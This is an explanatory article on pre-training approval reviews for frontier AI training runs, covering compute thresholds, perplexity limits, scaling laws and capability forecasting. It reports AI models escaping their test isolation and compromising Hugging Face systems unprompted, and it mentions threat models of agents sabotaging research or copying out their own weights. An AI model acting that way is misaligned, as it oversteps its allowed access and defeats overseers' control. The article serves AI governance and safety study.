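# Approval reviews before frontier AI training runs

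## What a review before training decides

In a pre-training review, an AI developer decides whether to approve a large training run, approve it with conditions, delay it or refuse it. The reviewers ask whether the resulting model is likely to be dangerous, and whether the protections it would need will be ready in time. Since the model does not exist yet, they have to rely on forecasts, tests of earlier models and the state of the company's defences.

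The name "pre-training review" is slightly awkward because the field calls the first stage of making a model "pretraining", without the hyphen. The review can come before that stage or before a later one.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It begins as a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During pretraining, usually the longest stage, the network predicts text and other data from an enormous collection, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without asking the developer.

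Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The calculations from here on use an invented case, "the example run", which takes 3×10^26 FLOP. Its predecessor took 5×10^25, so the example run uses six times as much computation. The gap is probably wider in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data since a reference model, because those gains usually grow from one model to the next. If the developer has 50,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, together they do 2×10^19 a second, and the run takes 1.5×10^7 seconds, or about 174 days.

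During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault does not wipe out the work. Each checkpoint is a usable model, so the run produces usable models before day 174, weak at first and stronger later.

After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and software rewards success. An RL run can be large and risky enough to need its own review. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, capability improvements come increasingly from "post-training", the refinement that follows the main training on data and includes RL.

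After training, the developer's own staff are the first to use the model. Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. A developer can hold a review before each stage. Reviewers can test the model before they decide on internal use or release, but before training they have only a plan to assess.

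### What the reviewers can decide

Reviewers usually judge the plan against the company's frontier safety policy, its published rules linking capability thresholds to required protections. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which stronger protections become mandatory. These protections include weight security, which stops outsiders and insiders from stealing the model's weights, and deployment safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules, which limit misuse or harmful behaviour once the model is in use. Weight security has to work as soon as the weights are worth stealing, but most deployment safeguards can wait until somebody uses the model.

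The developer may set out its reasoning in a safety case, a format from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Before training, the developer would use a safety case to defend the training run rather than deployment.

| Decision | What it could mean for the example run |
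|---|---|
| Approve | Training starts on the planned date under the protections already in place. |
| Approve with conditions | Training starts, but the team must stop at 1.5×10^26 FLOP, test the checkpoint and ask again. |
| Train a smaller model | The team cuts the run to 10^26 FLOP, twice the predecessor's compute instead of six times. |
| Change the method | The run keeps its size, but the team takes certain virology texts out of the data. |
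| Delay | The run waits until a named piece of security work passes its test. |
| Refuse | The team drops the plan, and anyone who wants to revive it must bring a new one. |

Approving a smaller model or a changed method amounts to approving a different run. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) includes both options, but warns that a change of method should remove the underlying problem, not merely improve the model's score on the available tests. In case a run is delayed, it advises developers to have other useful work ready for the idle chips and to avoid promising customers or investors firm release dates for particular models. A company that has made such promises can still delay a run, but the decision will be more painful.

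### Why decide before the model exists

The main reason is theft. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points to an asymmetry between training a model and using it. If a public service turns out to be harmful, the company can switch it off and the harm from that service stops. Stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights are still there. (The company could delete them, but few would want to delete something so expensive.)

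Theft becomes a serious concern once a checkpoint crosses a capability threshold, since earlier checkpoints are hardly worth stealing. Suppose the example run crosses that threshold at 2×10^26 FLOP, two thirds of the way through, on about day 116. The company then holds dangerous weights for the remaining 58 days of training, before a review tied to release would begin.

Strong protection against theft can also take months or years to build, since it may require new hardware, separate networks and different working habits for hundreds of researchers. If the example run needed a nine-month security project, and the company began it on the first day of training, the project would finish about five months after the dangerous checkpoint appeared. OpenAI tightened security in its research environments while frontier work was already under way, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical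 capabilities* (2026) reports great cost and delays to that research. A significant number of workloads were still paused when OpenAI wrote it.

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the example run costs about $417 million in computing. By day 116 the developer has spent roughly $280 million and can finish the model for another $140 million. Even if the developer ignores the money already spent, as economists would advise, finishing becomes a better deal every day, because the remaining cost falls while the value of the finished model stays the same. If the run is refused before it starts, the company loses its plans and some preparation.

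A model may also cause harm before its release. METR lists employees misusing it for ideological or practical reasons, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) sabotaging research or copying their own weights out of the company's computers. Some of this could happen during training.

### The case for waiting until release

Most product safety testing happens after the product is built. Engineers crash-test finished cars, and regulators ask for trials of working medical devices. METR argues against relying on release tests for AI models, but grants that they make sense if most of the danger comes from malicious users or mass adoption. Release exposes a model to far more people and situations than any earlier stage, and it is also when the evidence about the model is best. A review before training has to rely on a forecast, which can be wrong in either direction.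 If the reviewers refuse a run that would have produced a harmless and useful model, nobody will find out that the forecast was wrong.

Company rules have tended to reflect this view. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required sufficient safeguards before deployment for models that reached the "High" threshold. Only models that reached "Critical", the level above, also needed safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release them.

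But release may come late or never. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. This is a small group guessing about the future, but if they are even partly right, a release review would never cover some of the most consequential models. Those models would still have effects outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, since a company that speeds up its research with an unreleased model is already shaping the products it will sell later.

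The tests that a release review depends on also carry risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal tests of this kind, which measured hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target that company.

These arguments count strongly against reviewing only at release. They are weaker support for a review before training, because a company could catch much of the internal misuse by reviewing the model after training but before staff get broad access. METR treats testing before widespread internal use as the minimum. But a review at that stage cannot protect weights that already exist, or recover the months the security team should have spent building protections. The case for deciding before training therefore rests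 mostly on the risk of theft and the time needed to build protections, and it is strongest where the missing protection is slow to build. An early review also doesn't replace later ones. METR wants companies to keep testing before release, and a forecast would be a poor basis for selling a model if nobody checked it against the finished version.

### Where the idea came from

Shevlane and colleagues set out a fairly complete version of the proposal in 2023. The group of 21, which included staff of three leading developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted a "training risk assessment" before every frontier run. The developer would study weaker models, including those from previous runs and small experimental ones built in preparation for the new run. It would look for unwanted changes that come with greater scale and try to forecast what the planned model would do. Sufficiently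 worrying results would justify delaying a scheduled run or pausing one in progress. The group thought that a mature governance system might also require an outside auditor or regulator to approve a risky run.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) found wide support for the principle among experts. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, they sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and received 51 responses. Forty-eight respondents (94%) agreed that companies should conduct a risk assessment before training powerful models, 40 of them strongly, and three disagreed. For assessment before deployment, 98% agreed and nobody disagreed, while 78% supported registering large training runs with a state body.

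These figures show little more than that the idea was respectable in 2023. The researchers chose respondents with a record in AI safety and governance, and suspected that the abstract wording had increased agreement. It is easy to favour "a risk assessment" when the statement leaves out who conducts it and what happens if the result is bad. The researchers also did not ask respondents for their reasons. Perhaps their most telling finding, which came from outside the questionnaire, was that they could find no public information about companies assessing risk before training, although several already did extensive assessments before deployment.

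The UK government took up the idea that autumn in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before an international summit on AI safety. The document advised companies to devote resources to risk assessments before development, because people could leak or steal a high-risk model once it existed, and merely possessing some models might be dangerous. It also suggested that companies justify a training run to the authorities before starting it. The justification would include the maximum compute they planned to use, the dangerous capabilities they predicted and evidence from small models that the full run was acceptable. These were options rather than binding rules, and the document still gave priority to assessment before deployment.

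At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", which leaves a company plenty of room to decide that an assessment before training is not appropriate. They made a firmer promise that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. In principle, this commits them to refusing a training run in such a case. But the commitments were voluntary, the companies wrote the thresholds themselves, and the text did not explain how anyone would establish, before training, that a model was going to cross one.

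Companies began to describe these reviews in detail only in 2026. That year, OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* then called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.

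## Which training runs need a review, and when it happens

A frontier developer starts many training runs every year, and most are small experiments that don't need a review. The developer needs a rule for picking out the few that do, based on what staff know before a run starts: the planned compute, the method and how earlier models performed.

### A fixed amount of compute

The simplest rule requires a review of every run above a certain size, say 10^26 FLOP. The example run is three times that size. The developer can calculate a run's size in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. The result leaves little room for dispute, which is partly why some laws also use compute thresholds. The rule also covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for, because it doesn't rely on tests.

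The weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need about 1.7×10^25 in a year and 2.8×10^24 in two. A year from now, a developer could match the example run with 5×10^25 FLOP, the amount its predecessor took, and nobody would review it. If the true rate is only threefold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP now will still need only about 1.1×10^25 in two years.

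Lowering the threshold every year to keep pace would take it from 10^26 FLOP to 2.8×10^24 in two years. At the example run's prices, that is a drop from about $139 million to about $3.9 million. The threshold would then cover any organisation with a few million dollars to spend on computing, including many building models well behind the frontier.

Some frontier models already take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that this was true of most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) says outsiders had assumed far more. That assumption had some basis, because in early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025)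 quoted, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

A fixed threshold also misses a small model that learns from the outputs of a large one, unless the rule adds the large model's compute to the total.

### Growth since the last model

A second kind of rule compares the planned run with the last model the company tested. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for developers behind the leaders, requires a full set of dangerous-capability tests on any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. The developer also repeats the tests every six months, regardless of compute. It uses the results to write a "pre-scaleup safety case", which states how much further it can scale without crossing a threshold it has not prepared for. An outside organisation must approve the document, and the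 developer halts any training that would exceed the stated limit.

The example run uses six times its predecessor's compute. To find its effective compute, the developer also needs to know how much its methods have improved. One way to measure this is to train small models with both the old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. If the old method needs three times as much, the example run has 6 × 3 = 18 times its predecessor's effective compute, far above METR's multiple. With that threefold gain, any run above 6.7×10^25 FLOP would qualify, which is only a third more compute than the predecessor used.

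If the last safety case allowed tenfold growth, the example run would reach that limit at about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, after about 96 days of training. The developer would need a new approval by then, and would be wise to request it before training starts.

This rule stays useful longer than a fixed threshold because the point of comparison is updated as new models are developed. It also stops a company from avoiding review by scaling up in small steps, provided that each new model is compared with the last one reviewed, not the last one trained. But it depends on the company's own measurements. For a run with twice the predecessor's compute, an estimated gain of 1.9 gives a multiple of 3.8 and no review, while an estimate of 2.1 gives 4.2 and a review. Small experiments can't distinguish between these estimates with much confidence, and the people doing the measuring may well want the run to go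 ahead.

The multiple also doesn't account for how capable the developer's starting model was. Fourfold growth from a weak model is probably harmless, but twofold growth from a model just short of a capability threshold may not be.

### A forecast of dangerous ability

It seems more direct to review a run when the resulting model might cross a capability threshold. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Applying such a rule before training requires a forecast of the model's capabilities.

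A forecast can identify a modest run that starts just below a threshold, or a small specialised model that no compute rule would cover. But making a good forecast is most of the work of a review, so a company that must make one to decide whether to hold a review will be tempted to make a quick forecast and stop there.

METR addresses this with early signs that are easy to measure. Its template sets threshold scores on ordinary benchmarks, including tests of laboratory knowledge, hacking and programming, well below the level of human experts. The stricter rules apply to a developer once its model reaches any of these thresholds, or if it trains a model of any size specially on chemical or biological data. METR also asks developers to use scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, to estimate how much compute they would need to reach each threshold.

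The bar for holding a review should be much lower than the bar for refusing a run. A 10% chance that the example run will cross a dangerous threshold easily justifies spending a few weeks reviewing it, even though it is a weak reason to cancel the run. A low bar won't help with abilities that nobody chose to forecast, so a crude compute rule is still useful as a backstop.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

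Companies that use different benchmarks and measure their own efficiency gains can't easily agree on a common limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity as a shared measure to compare developers' models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

If a model gives the correct words in a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4, and it predicts about as well as someone guessing among four equally likely words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

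Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to go below certain levels until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each one.

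OpenAI published figures showing that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that the company's latest models are below 0.8, Stanciuc reports. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. Improvement in the models' measured capabilities did not speed up to match, as Radar Digital points out, and researchers disagree about why.

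Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit because it leaves out RL. Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, and Faisal gives their scores as 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

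Kaplan also expects developers to respond to a limit. They could pretrain smaller models and put them through more RL, which may be harder to do safely. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but still thinks the measure is highly useful, especially for following one company's models over time.

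A limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like the open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on the capabilities index still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Closed models may behave differently, since developers who can't improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

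Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these describe a dangerous model better, but a review before training can't use the capability score because the model doesn't exist yet. Developers can forecast loss from small runs and measure it throughout a large one, so perplexity could work well as one trigger for a review, or as a point at which the developer must stop the run and ask for approval again. However, a planned loss above the limit doesn't show that the finished model will be safe.

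### Where a run starts

If RL can take a model from 127 to 149 with hardly any change in loss, a major RL run needs its own trigger for review. Total compute is a poor trigger. Suppose the finished example model becomes the base for five separate RL runs of 2×10^25 FLOP each. If the rule counts only new compute, all five runs fall below 10^26 and none gets a review. If it counts all the compute that went into the weights, even an afternoon spent tuning the model's tone requires one. A rule that requires a review when compute quadruples would also miss these runs, since each adds less than 7% to the compute already used.

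The table shows how four triggers would treat the example run and three other invented cases.

| Planned run | Above 10^26 FLOP | At least 4× effective compute | Forecast to cross a threshold | Major RL run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example run | Yes | Yes, 18× | Yes, if the forecast is good | No |
| A rival's equal of it a year later, at 5×10^25 FLOP, following a much weaker model | No | Yes | Yes, if the forecast is good | No |
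| An RL run of 2×10^25 FLOP on the finished example model | No, counting new compute | No | Only if the forecast includes RL | Yes |
| A model of 10^24 FLOP trained on virus genomes | No | No | Only if somebody makes a forecast | No |

"Major" still needs a definition. A company could compare each RL run with its largest previous one, and also count as major any run that teaches a sensitive skill such as hacking or gives the model live access to the internet. For RL runs, what the model practises probably matters more than the number of computing operations.

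Pretraining and everything built on it could instead count as a single run, approved once at the start. That saves meetings, but the developer may not have designed the later RL runs when pretraining begins, so reviewers would be approving plans they had not seen. A workable compromise is to approve pretraining along with a stated allowance for RL, say 3×10^25 FLOP on named kinds of task, and require a new review for anything outside that allowance.

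Even when RL runs have their own reviews, the pretraining reviewers need to consider RL, because someone who steals the base model could put it through RL without any review. The reviewers should therefore judge whether the base weights are protected well enough based on what a capable outsider could turn them into.

### Choosing the date

A company can hold the review when it approves the budget, after the last small-scale tests, or on launch day. In the example, the run gets its budget a year before launch and finishes its small-scale tests a month before.

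Holding the review at budget approval leaves time to act on the decision. If the run needs the nine-month security project described earlier, the team can finish it three months before launch. The company also won't yet have ordered chips or promised the model to customers. But the developer has little evidence at that point. It doesn't yet know how much its methods will improve, and estimates from twofold to sixfold would put the example run's effective compute at 12 to 36 times its predecessor's.

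After the small-scale tests, the method is nearly final and the forecast is about as good as it will get. Starting the nine-month project then would delay the run by eight months. Leaving 50,000 chips idle for eight months would cost about $580 million at $2 per chip-hour, more than the run itself. The company would find other work for most of the chips, but the reviewers would still be under great pressure to accept weaker security. Ortutay reports that the pretraining delay Anthropic announced in November 2026, partly to improve its security, was for at least six weeks. That can be enough time to finish work already under way, but not to complete a nine-month project that hasn't started.

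By the day a training run starts, the chips are reserved and the engineers are waiting, so it is too late to properly judge whether the run should go ahead. But that is the only day on which anyone can check that the run about to start is the one the reviewers approved.

It is probably best to split the decision into stages. At budget approval, the reviewers use a deliberately pessimistic forecast to decide which protections the company must start building early because they take a long time. After the small-scale tests, the reviewers decide whether the run may go ahead, and on what conditions. On launch day, somebody compares the final settings with the approved plan and confirms that the required security tests have passed. If the compute has grown or a test is still outstanding, the run goes back to the reviewers.

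## Forecasting what the trained model will be able to do

Reviewers need a forecast when the company approves the budget, and a better one after the small-scale tests. Forecasters usually start by estimating the finished model's loss from the planned compute, using a curve fitted to smaller training runs. They then use a second curve to convert loss, or effective compute, into an expected score on a test of a dangerous ability. They forecast loss well, but their forecasts of ability are much less reliable.

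### From compute to loss

Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, falls as a model gets better at predicting unseen text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that the results fitted a simple equation, known as a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the finished model's loss, N is its number of weights, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict the next word perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

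Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Because the exponents α and β are small, loss falls slowly as developers add weights and training data. To halve the penalty for limited model size, a developer needs nearly eight times as many weights.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The example run could therefore spend its 3×10^26 FLOP on 10^12 weights and 5×10^13 tokens. Suppose its predecessor had 4.1×10^11 weights and trained on 2×10^13 tokens. With the 2022 constants, the equation gives:

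- Predecessor: 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.077 = 1.813
- Example run: 1.69 + 0.034 + 0.060 = 1.784

Six times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.03. A real developer would fit the constants to its own models, because the constants depend on the data and the network's design.

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to try to predict how well GPT-4 would write short computer programs. A run a thousandth the size of the example run would cost about $420,000 at the same prices, so a developer could afford many of them.

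The programming forecast was more limited than the loss forecast. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems in the test and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4's performance closely matched the prediction on the group OpenAI published as its example, which had 23 problems. The predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Another task tested whether a model could judge a bet without being swayed by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend, so a forecast that extended it would have got the direction wrong.

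### From loss to a test score

A reviewer can't tell from a loss of 1.784 whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. To predict that, the developer needs a test of the ability and a curve that links test scores to loss or effective compute. Effective compute is often more convenient because it can include improvements in method.

Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they usually trace an S: slow gains at first, fast gains in the middle and slow gains again near the top. Forecasters straighten the S by converting each score into a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. For a score p,

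logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has even odds and a logit of 0. A score of 73% has a logit of 1, and 27% has a logit of −1. Adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting score.

Suppose the example run's predecessor scores 40% on a dangerous-capability test, and smaller runs suggest that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.0 logit. The example run has 18 times its predecessor's effective compute. The forecast then takes four steps:

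1. The predecessor's logit is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.
2. An 18-fold increase is log10(18) = 1.26 tenfold increases.
3. The new logit is −0.41 + 1.0 × 1.26 = 0.85.
4. Converted back, the score is 1/(1 + e^−0.85), or about 70%.

The slope of 1.0 is an estimate. If its standard deviation is 0.4, the true slope has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 0.6 and 1.4, which gives forecasts from 59% to 79%. The developer may also have mismeasured how much its methods improved, so the table covers the range from 12 to 36 times the predecessor's effective compute.

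| Gain per tenfold effective compute | 12× | 18× | 36× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 logits | 56% | 59% | 63% |
| 1.0 logits | 66% | 70% | 76% |
| 1.4 logits | 75% | 79% | 85% |

For this run, the forecast depends more on the slope than on the exact improvement in methods, and least on the number of questions in the test. If the predecessor's 40% comes from 100 questions, chance alone gives its logit a standard deviation of about 0.2, which widens the range only slightly, to between 58% and 80%. The developer would do better to spend money on more small training runs than on more questions.

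This calculation assumes the S-curve is correct. If the ability improves suddenly after some point, or a new training method changes the slope, the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, investigated why scaling laws predict loss well but particular test scores poorly. They studied multiple-choice tests and traced the problem to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the correct text, but a multiple-choice score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

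On a question with four options, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and the others 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give the correct answer 0.40 but one wrong answer 0.45, so it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change with scale, and those probabilities change much less regularly than the correct answer's. Marking answers right or wrong also discards information about how close the model came.

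Many dangerous-capability tests aren't multiple choice. A hacking test, for instance, may require the model to break into a computer, which takes a long series of steps. These tests create a different problem, because steady improvement at each step produces a sudden rise in the final score. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes only 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 98% it finishes 67%.

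Small models may fail a difficult task every time, which leaves the forecaster no trend to extrapolate. The developer can instead score the separate steps, run hundreds of attempts to detect rare successes, or measure how much probability the model assigns to a known correct solution. These measures usually start to improve before the pass rate does. But they are less direct evidence of danger, since a model that can do every step with help may still fail to complete the task alone.

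### Learning from other developers' models

A developer with only a few earlier models can use results from other companies. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) avoided the expense of training models at many sizes by using about 100 public ones. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so a few numbers can summarise most of a model's ability. The researchers found that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those numbers, and that performance on harder tasks followed a smooth S-curve as those numbers rose.

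"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" found that GPT-4's performance as an agent could be predicted precisely from its results on simpler tests, and that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly were predictable from small models. This suggests that reviewers could use simple tests to estimate the results of long and possibly hazardous ones. But GPT-4 already existed, so these were predictions of known results. The method also works only if general ability translates into agent performance in a new model as it did in earlier ones. That may well not be true of a model that has had much more RL on hacking tasks.

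*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting model capabilities. Some predicted a test score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. The researchers tried the methods on 38 existing models, withholding the later results. They then chose a two-step method that uses a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, and uses that rating to predict its scores on agent tests.

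In February 2025, researchers forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. They expected ordinary agents, with little work put into their prompts and tools, to solve 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was somewhat too high, though decent for one made almost a year ahead. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their method left out recent gains from letting models do more computation while answering.

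A forecast based on release date is of limited use in a pre-training review because it applies to the frontier in general and would not change if the developer halved the size of the run. It can serve as a check at budget approval. If the company's own forecast puts its next model far below where the industry is expected to be by then, the people approving the budget should ask why the company wants to build it.

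### Forecasting reinforcement learning

The scaling law for pretraining leaves out RL, even though RL can greatly increase a model's ability while barely changing its loss. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent law for RL. Their study used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a regularly updated survey, gives their equation as:

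r(C) = r0 + (A − r0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here r(C) is the share of tasks the model solves after RL compute C, and r0 is its starting share. A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited RL, so it differs from the A in the pretraining law. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks at the start of an RL run, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway between the two after 10,000 chip-hours, with B equal to 1. Most of the gain comes fairly early, as the model solves 40% of tasks at the halfway point, 50% after 30,000 chip-hours and 56% after 90,000.

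To check the equation, the researchers tested the model every 100 training steps on 1,000 tasks kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. Their largest run took 100,000 chip-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of that run, and it predicted the second half well. That is impressive for RL, which has a reputation for being erratic, but the extrapolation was only twofold, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated its pretraining law ten-thousandfold.

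A short early segment of a run can mislead because it isn't enough to determine the ceiling. A second run might also start at 20% but have a ceiling of 90% and a halfway point of 19,000 hours. After 4,000 hours, the first run would be at 31% and the second at 32%, a gap that noise could easily hide. After 90,000 hours, they would be at 56% and 78%. A reviewer who approved a long RL run based on its first 4,000 hours could badly misjudge its later performance. Khatri and colleagues left out roughly the first 1,500 hours of each run when fitting their curves.

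The held-out tasks were also of the same kind as the training tasks. Reviewers care about carry-over to dangerous skills, and a curve for mathematics problems doesn't directly forecast help with hacking. The curve also depends on the starting model. In the survey's account, a much larger model matched and then passed a smaller one while using only a sixth as much RL compute, so a developer can't simply copy the predecessor's RL curve onto the example run.

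Another shortcut is to extrapolate the weights themselves. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) covers eight models and seven RL algorithms. A single dominant direction of change in the weights accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and the weights moved along it at a nearly steady rate. The researchers extended that movement from a short early stretch of training to approximate the final model, and the approximation kept more than 96% of the final model's reasoning performance. If this works on frontier models, a safety team could build a rough copy of the later model and test it for dangerous abilities early in the real run. Someone who stole a few early checkpoints might also be able to build such a copy.

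### Testing smaller models and checkpoints

These forecasts all depend on good measurements of existing models. The predecessor is usually the best starting point because it is closest in ability to the planned model. Smaller models trained with the new method can show whether the slope has changed, provided they score above zero.

Once training starts, the developer can test a partly trained checkpoint and revise the forecast. Suppose the reviewers have ordered a pause at 1.5×10^26 FLOP, halfway through the example run. The checkpoint then has nine times the predecessor's effective compute and is forecast to score 63%. If it scores 75%, the gain so far has been about 1.6 logits per tenfold increase in effective compute, instead of the forecast 1.0. At that rate the finished model would score 83%, above the original forecast range. If the checkpoint scores 55%, the finished model should reach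 only about 60%.

A checkpoint taken from the middle of a run tends to underperform because it has missed two later stages of training. Pretraining normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which noticeably improve the model. RL then teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. The team should therefore put a copy of the checkpoint through a short version of both stages before testing it, because otherwise the team may conclude that a model is safe when its training is just unfinished.

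### Gains from tools and prompting

People usually get more out of a model after its release than its developer did at first. They find better prompts, let it search the web or run programs, and have it make several attempts and check them. Researchers call this elicitation. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the scaling laws for training don't cover it.

Ruan and colleagues showed that some of these gains are predictable. They forecast how much a model would benefit from writing out its reasoning before answering, and from taking the most common answer among several attempts. The benefit changes as models become more capable, so a technique that did little for one model may help its successor more.

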